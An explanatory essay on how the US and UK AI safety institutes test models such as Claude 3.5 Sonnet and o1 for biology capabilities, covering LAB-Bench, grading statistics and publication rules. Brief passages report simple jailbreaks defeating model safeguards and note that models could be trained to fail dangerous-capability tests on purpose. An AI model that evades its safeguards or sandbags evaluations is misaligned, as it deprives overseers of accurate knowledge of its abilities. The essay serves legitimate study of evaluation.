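# Government Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Models on Biology: The US and UK Safety Institutes' Published Reports

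## The two institutes and how they test a model's knowledge of biology

In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes published two joint reports on AI models they had tested before release. The first, of 19 November, covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, of 18 December, covers OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests of both models in several fields, including hacking, software development and biology. For biology, the US institute published only limited results, based mainly on multiple-choice questions, and the UK institute published none, though both published findings in the other fields. The news service MLex pointed out the gap on the day of the first report, in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

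The institutes use "pre-deployment testing" to mean testing a model during a limited period of access before its developer releases it to the public. Developers grant this access voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI saw the initial findings before they released their models. The institutes published their reports four weeks after the release of the new Sonnet and about two weeks after the release of o1.

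### Two public bodies without a regulator's powers

The UK government set up its institute in November 2023 as the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The government was concerned that most testing happened inside the leading companies, to no common standard, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Ministers also argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

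The Biden administration announced the American institute in the same days, while the UK was hosting an international summit on AI safety. The Commerce Department would create it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would support the department's duties under a new executive order, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. Congress had no part in creating it, and as late as June 2026, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had only just advanced a bill to put the institute into law.

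Both institutes have since changed their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its abbreviation, AISI. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and he named biosecurity as one of the risks to concentrate on. The US institute's name changed again in 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance of 16 October 2026 from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

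The US institute has stayed within NIST under each of its names, though its position there looks less settled than that suggests. An Associated Press story of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the institute had also grown closer to the White House, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there.

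Neither institute licenses models or certifies them as safe. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. In the report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to use the results to judge whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, part of a public catalogue hosted at MIT, likewise records that the institutes reported results but made no statement on safety or fitness for release. The UK institute does not certify models partly because its staff judged the science of testing too young to support certification, as they explained in a post on its methods, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A body that cannot stop a release has influence mainly through what it tells the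 developer and the public, so its choice of what to publish matters a great deal.

### Why governments test for biology

The institutes say they test models on biology because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, a property known as dual use. In the Sonnet report, they list areas of biology in which AI is advancing quickly, such as the design of new proteins, the analysis of large sets of genetic data and automated laboratories. They expect these advances to benefit medicine and manufacturing, but also see a risk that the same capabilities could help harmful actors make and use dangerous biological agents. A model could give much the same help with pathogens to someone developing a life-saving treatment as to someone planning an attack.

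Directly testing whether a model can help someone cause mass harm would be dangerous, so testers use proxies, which are safer tasks that require some of the same skills. The US tests of both models therefore measured help with practical research, such as reading data and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The Sonnet report states that these tests left out "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". Any conclusion about danger then depends on a further argument that skill at the proxy carries over to the harmful task.

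UK AISI calls the groundwork for that argument risk modelling. Analysts first set out the specific pathways by which a capability could lead to harm, then identify where an AI model would remove a barrier, and then choose tests that bear on those points. The institute also wants to set capability thresholds in advance, meaning levels of ability that should trigger some protective action. Detailed risk models are difficult to build because they often require highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

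Other government agencies hold much of that information. The day after the Sonnet report, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US institute chairs and which covers chemical and biological security, among other areas. Its first members included the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that specialists from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with the biology tests.

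### Question sets

The simplest test is a fixed list of questions with known answers. In a harmless example, a model might be given a table of plant growth under four kinds of light and asked which light produced the tallest plants. LAB-Bench, the public question set behind the US biology results, has a similar category. Software can mark multiple-choice answers. For open-ended answers, the UK institute uses a second model to mark them, following instructions from experts in the field, and checks its marks against those of human graders.

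Question sets are fast and cheap to run, and testers can give the same questions to any number of models. However, a right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a guess. Suppose a model can answer 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest. It will score about 55 per cent. If it can also rule out two wrong options on each remaining question, it will score about 70 per cent, although it still has to guess on just as many questions. For this reason, both institutes regard open-ended questions as more informative.

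The content of the questions also matters. By 2024 the leading models matched or nearly matched experts on many tests of textbook knowledge, and US AISI and UK AISI considered further small gains on such tests nearly worthless as evidence about risk. Even with better questions, a score far below the experts' is a fairly good sign that a model lacks something important, but a score at or above theirs shows only that testers need other methods to find out whether the model would help anyone in a laboratory. UK AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

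### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model uses software tools over a series of steps. The testers' program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a proposed action. The program carries out that action on an isolated virtual computer, adds the outcome to the record and sends everything back, until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. For example, a task could give a model a long stretch of tomato DNA and ask how often a certain short pattern of letters occurs in it. A model without tools would have to count by inspection, which language models do badly, but one with a programming tool can write a few lines of code to do the count.

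Such tests are meant to be realistic, since real users often have similar tools. Where tools raise a model's score, US AISI and UK AISI therefore treat the higher score as the more accurate guide to benefits and risks. But the score also depends on the testers' program. A clumsy set-up can make a capable model fail, and a later user with more time may find a better one. In the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) note that their error bars leave out this variation. They also spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so the results may understate what a determined user could achieve. An agent working on a virtual computer handles no physical material, so its success is little evidence that a person could carry out the corresponding work at a bench.

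### Expert probing

Some of a model's strengths and weaknesses show only in conversation, so in expert probing a specialist works with the model directly and judges the quality of its help. For example, a food microbiologist might describe a batch of yoghurt that failed to set and see whether the model asks sensible questions, finds the likely cause and notices when its first suggestion makes no sense. UK AISI distinguishes scenario-based probing, in which the expert takes the model through well-defined steps, from goal-based probing, in which the expert starts with a broad aim and explores how far the model can get.

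Probing can reveal errors that a beginner would not catch and useful advice that a question set would not elicit. However, it takes a lot of skilled labour. Testers cover fewer areas than automated tests do and usually try each scenario only once, so the result is closer to an expert opinion than to a measured rate. Another expert, or the same one on another day, might form a different impression.

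### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and how well they do it with ordinary tools such as web search. A suitable harmless task would be extracting DNA from strawberries, a common classroom experiment. If 12 of 40 novices succeed with web search alone, and 18 of another 40 succeed with web search and a model, the success rates are 30 and 45 per cent and the uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so chance alone could easily have produced it. A convincing study would need more people or a larger effect.

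Of the four methods, uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments want to know, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do. In both joint reports, US AISI and UK AISI recommend laboratory uplift studies as future work. In the second, they write that without such studies the US institute is "uncertain" how o1's biological capabilities translate into real-world risk. But uplift studies are slow and need careful design, and no institute can run one for every capability of concern. The result is also still a proxy, because the task has to be harmless and volunteers may differ from attackers in patience and motive. The method is still under discussion, and on 24 November 2026 the US institute asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

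To limit costs, the UK institute aims to test in tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they point to a relevant jump in capability, staff move on to manual work and some expert probing. The most serious findings lead to full expert probing and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks. UK AISI describes this as an ideal it has not yet reached, and it does not know how reliably the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones. If a quick test misses a dangerous capability, staff may never run the slower test that would have caught it.

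### Reading a score

A score of 60 per cent means little on its own, so testers compare it with two other figures. One is the human expert baseline, which is the score of trained biologists on the same questions. This baseline depends on whether the experts had internet access, how much time they had, and how much reason they had to try hard, so a model can appear to beat the experts because they were rushed.

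A reference model is a model already available to the public, which testers run alongside the new one. If the new model does no better than one people have used for months, its release probably adds little to what a malicious user can already obtain. But this comparison can miss a large gain that builds up over several releases, each only slightly better than the last. It can also favor some models over others. For the Sonnet tests, the institutes had tuned their agent programs particularly to the two versions of Sonnet, which may have put the OpenAI reference models at a disadvantage.

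Safeguards are measures that stop a model from answering harmful requests. They complicate tests of knowledge because a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it, and users can often get round the refusal with specially worded inputs called jailbreaks. UK AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, as well as the version meant for the public. In the United States, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Results from such a version show what a model can do, which may be much more than an ordinary user would get from it.

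The people who run these tests accumulate knowledge that could be harmful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. UK AISI describes holding such information in its account of security, though it does not use Bostrom's term. The information includes how people can misuse AI systems, how to draw out harmful capabilities and how to remove safeguards. The institute also holds developers' commercial secrets. It splits its staff into groups with different levels of access, gives people sensitive material only if they need it for their work, and uses code names for the companies and for each pre-deployment exercise.

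## November 2023 to October 2024: publication rules and the first UK results

When the UK government founded its institute in November 2023, it promised openness only in general terms. In the founding paper, it wrote that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. The institute would share its findings, as appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. It would also send test results to other countries where companies planned to deploy a model, if it could do so safely and securely. The paper did not set a timetable for publication or specify who would decide what was appropriate to share.

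The government also saw the institute as a possible go-between for AI companies. Competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what these companies can tell one another, and a trusted public body might pass on information they could not exchange directly. Companies will share information with such a body only if they expect it to keep some of it confidential, so this role was always likely to conflict with publishing results.

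### The February 2024 rules

The UK AI Safety Institute set out more specific rules in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published on 9 February. The institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, because anyone who knew them could manipulate the results. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of the results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information".

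A developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model on the answers to make it look more skilled than it is. In tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score is bad news, the developer would gain more by training the model to get the questions wrong. UK AISI wrote in October 2024 that someone might in future manipulate AI systems to fail particular tests.

In spring 2024 the institute made Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, freely available. Outsiders could then use it to put questions to a model and mark the answers, but the release did not include the institute's own biology questions.

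The rules were broad enough for the institute to withhold almost any biology result. They covered developers' proprietary information, the state's national security information, and "sensitive" information, which the institute did not define. The institute also did not commit to telling readers when it had withheld a result.

### The microbiology questions

The February statement also contained the institute's first published figures on biology. Its researchers had analysed how a set of language models performed on 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023, and found that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent.

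Chance cannot explain a rise of that size, because the standard error of a 60 per cent score on 101 questions is about five percentage points. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would get about a quarter of them right, so the starting score of 5 per cent suggests that the models had to write their own answers or that the marking was strict.

The figures are much less informative about how capable the models had become. The institute did not name the models, describe the questions or report how biologists scored on them, so 60 per cent could be the level of a good student or of a specialist. It used the series to support its claim that future models would probably be much more capable in fields that matter for misuse. It was less sure whether harmful or defensive uses would develop faster.

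The series appeared in an account of the institute's work for the November 2023 summit, where the institute showed politicians, companies and researchers what current AI systems could do. The institute cautioned that it had not intended the demonstrations as robust evaluation research.

In the same account, the institute compared language models with web search across several kinds of misuse. In many cases both gave users broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. In some uses, a model's coaching and help with troubleshooting might give people an advantage over web search. But the models were often wrong, and the institute thought they might leave a novice worse off. It published no numbers for this comparison and did not say which findings, if any, came from biology.

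### Five unnamed models

Fuller results came on 20 May 2024, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The institute had run the tests in April, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. They covered five language models from major developers, all already available to the public, which the institute identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. (In its October post, the institute gave the number as four. The May post has chemistry and biology results for five.)

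The models answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology. The questions fell into four groups and covered knowledge and skills relevant to security.

| Group | What a good answer needed | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Biology | Facts common in textbooks and online | Two for each question |
| Advanced Biology | Knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory experience | Eleven, each answering some of the questions |
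| Advanced Chemistry | Knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory experience | Three for each question |
| Automating Biology | Detailed understanding of laboratory robots, or of cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely for customers | Three for each question |

The questions resembled requests for help with scientific work, some from novices and some from experts trying to work faster. Novice questions were hard because many contained a misconception that the model had to detect. As a harmless example, someone might ask how long to boil a yoghurt culture to wake up the bacteria, and a good answer would explain that boiling kills them. The difficulty of expert questions came from their narrow topics or specialist terms.

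The institute refined the questions using the approach behind GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. GPQA is multiple-choice, but the institute asked for written answers.

For the human expert baseline, the institute used people with PhDs or relevant work experience in chemistry or biology. They knew the question format, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. These generous conditions make the baseline demanding.

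Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The institute ran each model five times and averaged the results, sorting answers into correct, partially correct and incorrect. Basic Biology was the easiest group. Two models fell short of the baseline:

- Yellow gave incomplete or partially complete answers more often than the experts and the other models. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.
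- Green was slightly weaker than the experts. The evidence here was thinner, with a corresponding figure of less than one in twenty.

Overall scores hid some variation by topic. Purple did better than the experts on Advanced Biology questions that called for ideas, because it combined very specific knowledge with creative suggestions for experiments. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, some models invented functions that did not exist. Users who ran the code would probably notice this mistake quickly, but they would be less likely to notice a plausible error in a written explanation.

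The institute concluded that people could use the models to obtain expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. The tests support that conclusion for questions of this kind, but "similar to experts" is an imprecise finding. The institute compared the models with small numbers of people, and comparisons this small can leave a moderate difference undetected. The institute acknowledged that the tests had focused on retrieving knowledge, not on planning or carrying out long scientific tasks.

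Because every question was private, models could not have memorised the answers from a published test, but nobody outside the institute could repeat the exercise or judge how hard the questions were. The hacking tests in the same post used 95 challenges from two public competitions, aimed at school and university students, plus ten private challenges. The institute reported that models did about as well on the private ones, which suggested that leaked solutions had not inflated the scores. It published no such comparison for biology.

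Readers also could not tell which developer had made the weaker models, though each developer received detailed findings on its own model. The institute's post gave no reason for leaving out the names, and protecting an unreleased product could not have been the reason because the models were already on sale.

The post also reported on safeguards. Staff asked four of the models harmful questions, some from a public set and some private. With simple jailbreaks, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. To check whether jailbreaks made answers less accurate, the institute tried them on harmless questions about similar subjects and saw no substantial fall in accuracy. It did not break these results down by field, so they do not show how well the safeguards worked for biology.

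### Marking the answers

Five models, five runs and hundreds of written answers per run produced too much text for people to mark alone. The institute used another language model as an automated grader and adjusted it to agree more closely with human experts. When tested on answers not used for the adjustment, the grader accepted fewer than 1 per cent of those that humans had judged incorrect, so wrong answers probably did little to inflate the models' scores. The institute did not report how often the grader marked good answers as wrong.

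The grader was less reliable on partially correct answers. The institute measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for the fact that two markers will sometimes agree by luck. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two markers grade the same 100 answers, and each calls 50 correct, 30 partially correct and 20 incorrect. If they assigned those grades at random, they would agree on about 38 answers (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52. To reach a kappa of about 0.8, they would have to agree on 88.

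The institute's grader had a kappa of 0.52 with human markers, while human markers had a kappa of 0.8 with one another. The actual rates of agreement also depend on how often markers gave each grade, which the institute did not publish. But another human expert would clearly have been a better substitute for a human expert than the grader was.

This weakness matters most for Yellow, which fell short largely because of incomplete and partially complete answers. A different marker might have graded those answers differently and found a larger or smaller gap. The finding that several models were close to the experts is less affected, because the grader rarely marked a wrong answer as correct. The institute said it had improved the grader after the exercise, but did not report a new kappa.

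The UK institute also planned harder tests. It was developing longer tasks in chemistry and biology, running randomised uplift studies, and working with government experts to test directly the capabilities that mattered most to national security. Results from those direct tests would be the hardest to publish under the February rules.

### Agreements between the institutes and with developers

On 1 April 2024, before the May results came out, the UK Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding committing their governments to work together (UK government, 2024). *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (UK government, 2024), an official note dated the next day, summarises the memorandum's main points without reproducing its text.

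According to the summary, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They would share information across all their activities, in line with national laws, regulations "and contracts". The contracts presumably include agreements with developers, in which case a company's terms with one institute could limit what that institute told the other. The summary does not cover whether the institutes would publish joint results, or what would happen if only one wanted to publish.

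The US institute secured its own access to unreleased models that summer. On 29 August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure capabilities and reduce risks, and it planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, for the trade site TechRepublic, that the memoranda were not legally binding.

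NIST's announcement did not include the memoranda or any terms on publication, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a company may review a draft report, ask the institute to remove something or block publication. Access is voluntary, so even without a formal veto, a company that disliked a report could decline to provide its next model.

### US guidance and the National Security Memorandum

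The US institute said more about what companies should disclose. In July 2024 it released a first draft of voluntary guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models like those Anthropic and OpenAI make. The draft recommends that developers publish regular reports that include the methods and results of pre-release tests. The reports should give as much detail as possible "without introducing risks to public safety", and describe safeguards as fully as possible without making them ineffective.

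The draft suggests that developers document each test's tasks, a representative sample of its data, and its method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Developers could publish this material or share it only with selected parties. The draft also suggests that they regularly inform people who are independent of the company and free to make its failings public.

Under its February rules, the UK institute routinely kept the details of its test methods confidential. In its draft, the US institute asks developers to disclose theirs unless disclosure would endanger the public. The draft is advice for developers, and government agencies and outside evaluators are explicitly not its focus. The US institute was therefore asking companies to be more open about their tests than the UK institute was about its own, but it did not make the same commitment itself.

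The draft singles out chemical and biological weapons as a risk that a company may lack the expertise to assess, because information about whether a model could help someone develop them may be closely guarded. NIST later revised the guidance and, in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments on a second draft until 15 March 2025.

President Biden gave the US institute firmer instructions on 24 October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The institute was to be the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and to lead unclassified pre-release tests in several fields, including biosecurity. If companies cooperated, it was to test at least two leading models within 180 days for capabilities that might threaten national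 security, including the ability to speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons.

The memorandum is specific about who should receive the findings. The text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an unofficial copy in a catalogue of AI policy documents, sets out several channels:

- Before a model's release, the institute would give feedback to the President's national security adviser, to other agencies as appropriate and to the developer.
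- Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, it would send the President a report summarising its findings, any need for measures to reduce risk and the adequacy of its methods.
- Other agencies that ran or funded safety tests would give the institute their results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

None of these channels reaches the public. The section on testing neither requires nor forbids publication of the results, so the institute could choose to publish unclassified findings.

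Biden wanted classified tests for the most sensitive work on biology. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the US institute had 210 days to draw up a plan for testing models' capacity to create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. The plan was to cover how to handle secret information and how to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for an attempt to develop weapons. The Energy Department would set up a pilot project to provide expertise and facilities. This arrangement would divide American biology testing into classified and unclassified parts, and the institute could in principle publish only the unclassified part.

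### Three tiers of testing

Also on 24 October, UK AISI published a post on early lessons from testing, describing what triggers each tier of its tests and how long each tier takes.

| Tier | When the institute uses it | What staff do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Light | To look quickly for possible concerns | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
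| 2, Standard | When tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in capability over earlier models | Work by hand to draw out the model's abilities, new ways round its safeguards, a close look at particular successes and failures, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| 3, Elevated | After a significant jump in capability or worrying findings in tier 2 | Full expert probing and possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

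A model that went through all three tiers in turn would probably need more than a month of testing. Developers may not want to delay a release that long, and UK AISI was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier version that closely resembled the final model. It had not decided how similar the two versions would have to be.

To save time, the institute prepares as much as it can before it gets access. Staff write and review the experiments, along with a draft report that includes the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. This should also make it harder to change the method later to suit the result. UK AISI did not list a decision on publication among the things it settles at this stage.

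The last parts of the post cover security and what the institute tells companies. Besides the staff groups and code names, UK AISI described regular staged attacks on its own computer systems to find weaknesses. It noted that testers might make a model more dangerous than the version they received, for example by removing safeguards or adding tools, and would then have to protect the result. It also wanted developers to guarantee that they would not log its tests, because a company running the model on its own computers could otherwise record the institute's questions and use them later.

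The institute had not yet worked out how much to tell developers. It wanted to share enough for them to trust the results and fix problems without revealing its full methods. It was also still working out how to tell them about findings that might bear on national security. The October post added nothing to the February rules on releasing results to the public.

The institute returned to the question of what it could publish in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Its list of posts dates this review to 13 November 2024, three weeks after the October post and six days before the Sonnet report. By then the institute had evaluated 16 models and carried out several joint exercises with the US government. It wrote that it could not release all its results, "since they often contain sensitive material", but did not say which fields that material came from or how much it had withheld.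 It had not named any of the models behind the biology figures it had published by then, which came from the microbiology questions and the May exercise.

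## November 2024: the report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 19 November 2024, six days after the UK institute's review of its first year, the two institutes published their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers could tell which model the biology results described and look up the questions, neither of which was possible with the UK institute's earlier figures.

During their limited period of access, staff first tried their tests on a separate "development set" of tasks and checked the results by hand for anything in the set-up that had held the model back. They adjusted their instructions and software, ran the full tests and reviewed the results. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI say they found and corrected a small number of bugs during this final review. These checks make a faulty set-up a less likely explanation for low scores.

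Anthropic received the initial findings and released the model on 22 October. Its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentioned the joint testing in one sentence but gave none of the institutes' findings, which did not become public for another four weeks. It did give Anthropic's own conclusion that the "ASL-2 Standard" remained appropriate. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and the standard is a set of protections under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* added that the company had tested the model for biological risks itself and had worked with METR, an independent evaluator.

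The institutes tested a pre-release version of the model and warned that an updated version might give different results. The technical report gives the release date as 10 October in one passage and 22 October in the introduction. The later date matches the one in the model's official label.

### What LAB-Bench contains

The biology results come from LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark), which the research organisation FutureHouse published in July 2024. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the benchmark's successor by several of the same researchers, describes LAB-Bench as the first benchmark of practical tasks in biological research. Earlier question sets had mostly tested textbook knowledge.

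The public version contained 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. That is about 80 per cent of the full set, according to *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper on a literature-search tool from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The US institute used 1,166 questions from five categories in its main tests.

| Category | Questions | What the model has to do | Python tools in the main tests |
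|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpret and manipulate DNA and protein sequences | Yes |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Reason through multi-step plans for molecular cloning | Yes |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Find and fix problems in laboratory procedures | No |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpret figures from biology papers | No |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpret tables from biology papers | No |

The questions in the other three categories are about particular papers, their supplementary files and entries in biological databases. Many of these questions are very hard for a model to answer correctly without a search tool.

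Molecular cloning means joining pieces of DNA and putting them into cells that copy them. Teaching laboratories use it to give bacteria a jellyfish gene that makes them glow green. The CloningScenarios questions come from situations in real projects.

For each ProtocolQA question, the question writers introduced a mistake into a real procedure. In a harmless example, they might give the wrong incubation temperature in a method for growing baker's yeast, describe a flask in which nothing grew, and ask what to change.

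SeqQA is more formulaic. It covers 15 common kinds of sequence task, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of another AI model. It has 600 public questions, an average of 40 for each kind.

The US institute thought SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA might be particularly relevant to biological risk. They test core skills for laboratory work with biological agents: analysing and altering sequences, making new combinations of DNA, and working out why a procedure went wrong. But a student making glowing bacteria needs the same skills, so a high score alone would not show that a model is dangerous.

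### Tools and forced answers

PhD-level experts provided the human baseline for LAB-Bench, and they could use outside software on the SeqQA and CloningScenarios questions. The US institute therefore let the models write and run Python code for those two categories, with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning, designing primers (short pieces of DNA), and organising data.

Staff made several trial runs with these tools, read the logs and changed the set-up when they found common errors, such as badly formatted inputs. They did not provide these tools for the other three categories because they did not expect the tools to help.

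LAB-Bench can include an option to abstain, labelled "Insufficient Information". In its main tests, the US institute made the models answer every question and counted the share they got right, so it did not have to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer compared with an abstention.

The experts had been free to abstain, however, so a direct comparison would have been unfair to them. A model that has to answer every question will get some right by luck, while an expert who abstains gets nothing. The institute corrected for this by giving the experts credit for each skipped question, equal to the chance that a random guess would be right:

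adjusted score = share answered correctly + (share skipped × chance of guessing correctly)

Suppose the experts answer 60 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly and abstain on 20 per cent. Random guesses would be right on a quarter of the skipped questions, which adds 5 percentage points:

0.60 + (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.65, or 65 per cent

The credit is smaller for the LAB-Bench questions that have more than four options. With five options, the adjusted score in this example would be 64 per cent.

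The correction probably still favours the models a little. A biologist who abstains can often rule out some of the options. If the experts in the example could have narrowed every skipped question to two options, guessing would have raised their score to 70 per cent. A model that has to answer benefits fully from this kind of partial knowledge. Where a model and the experts score similarly, the experts may therefore know somewhat more.

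### How precise the scores are

The institutes showed the uncertainty in each score with error bars of one standard error. They calculated it by taking the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions and dividing by the square root of the number of questions. If each answer scores 1 or 0 and a model gets half of them right, the standard deviation is about 0.5. The two extremes in the biology tests are then:

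- CloningScenarios, 33 questions: 0.5 / √33 ≈ 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points
- SeqQA, 600 questions: 0.5 / √600 ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

Two standard errors either side of a score give roughly a 95 per cent confidence interval. For a score of 50 per cent on CloningScenarios, that interval would be about 33 to 67 per cent, which could include both a weak model and a fairly good one. For the same score on SeqQA, it would be about 46 to 54 per cent.

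The SeqQA figure is probably too optimistic for judging skill with sequences in general. The formula treats the 600 questions as independent, but they are variations on 15 kinds of task, with 40 questions each. A model that cannot do one kind of task may get most of its 40 questions wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of the questions of each kind right, the set would be worth only 15 independent questions, and the standard error would be about 13 points.

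The real uncertainty is somewhere between 2 and 13 points. One reason to take the problem seriously is that models' scores varied greatly between kinds of task on the sequence questions in Laurent and colleagues' successor benchmark.

### The results

The technical report presents the biology scores in bar charts, and its text gives no accuracy figure for any category. For hacking, by contrast, the text gives exact percentages. The comparisons with the experts were as follows:

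| Category | Standard error at 50 per cent accuracy | Sonnet compared with experts, no tools | Sonnet compared with experts, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 2.0 points | Significantly worse | Slightly better |
| CloningScenarios | 8.7 points | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| ProtocolQA | 4.8 points | Significantly worse | Not tested |
| FigQA | 3.7 points | Significantly worse | Not tested |
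| TableQA | 3.2 points | Similar | Not tested |

Sonnet did slightly better than the experts in one of the three categories the US institute thought most relevant to risk, and significantly worse in the other two. Its weak result on ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting, is especially informative because a struggling novice would need that kind of help.

Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on SeqQA, but with tools it did better than the experts and all the reference models, which were the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Tools also significantly improved o1-preview's score. Many sequence tasks, like counting a pattern in tomato DNA, are far easier with a short program. Some of Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI models may have come from the set-up, which the institutes had tuned to the two versions of Sonnet.

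The tools had no clear effect on CloningScenarios. This is weak evidence that they were useless. Each question is worth three percentage points, so a real improvement of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Laurent and colleagues later found that tools substantially improved newer models' performance on a different set of cloning tasks.

The US institute also ran all eight categories without tools and with the option to abstain, following the original LAB-Bench procedure. It reported accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and precision, the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. If a model attempts 70 out of 100 questions and gets 42 right, its accuracy is 42 per cent and its precision is 60 per cent.

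The models generally attempted fewer questions than the experts and answered a smaller share of the attempted ones correctly, so skipping questions does not fully explain their lower accuracy. But in many cases the experts had used tools that the models did not have in this run, which explains part of the gap.

### What the public summary left vague

The institutes also published a short summary for general readers, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Its two findings on biology are both from the US institute, since the UK institute withheld its own. The US institute found that Sonnet performed about as well as the reference models on multiple-choice research questions, and significantly below the experts "in most instances". It also found that access to bioinformatic tools improved Sonnet's performance, "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines".

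Both statements are accurate, but the second could easily mislead readers, who might take "at times" to mean in several fields or by a wide margin. The technical report shows that Sonnet outperformed the experts in only one of the two categories it tried with tools, and only slightly.

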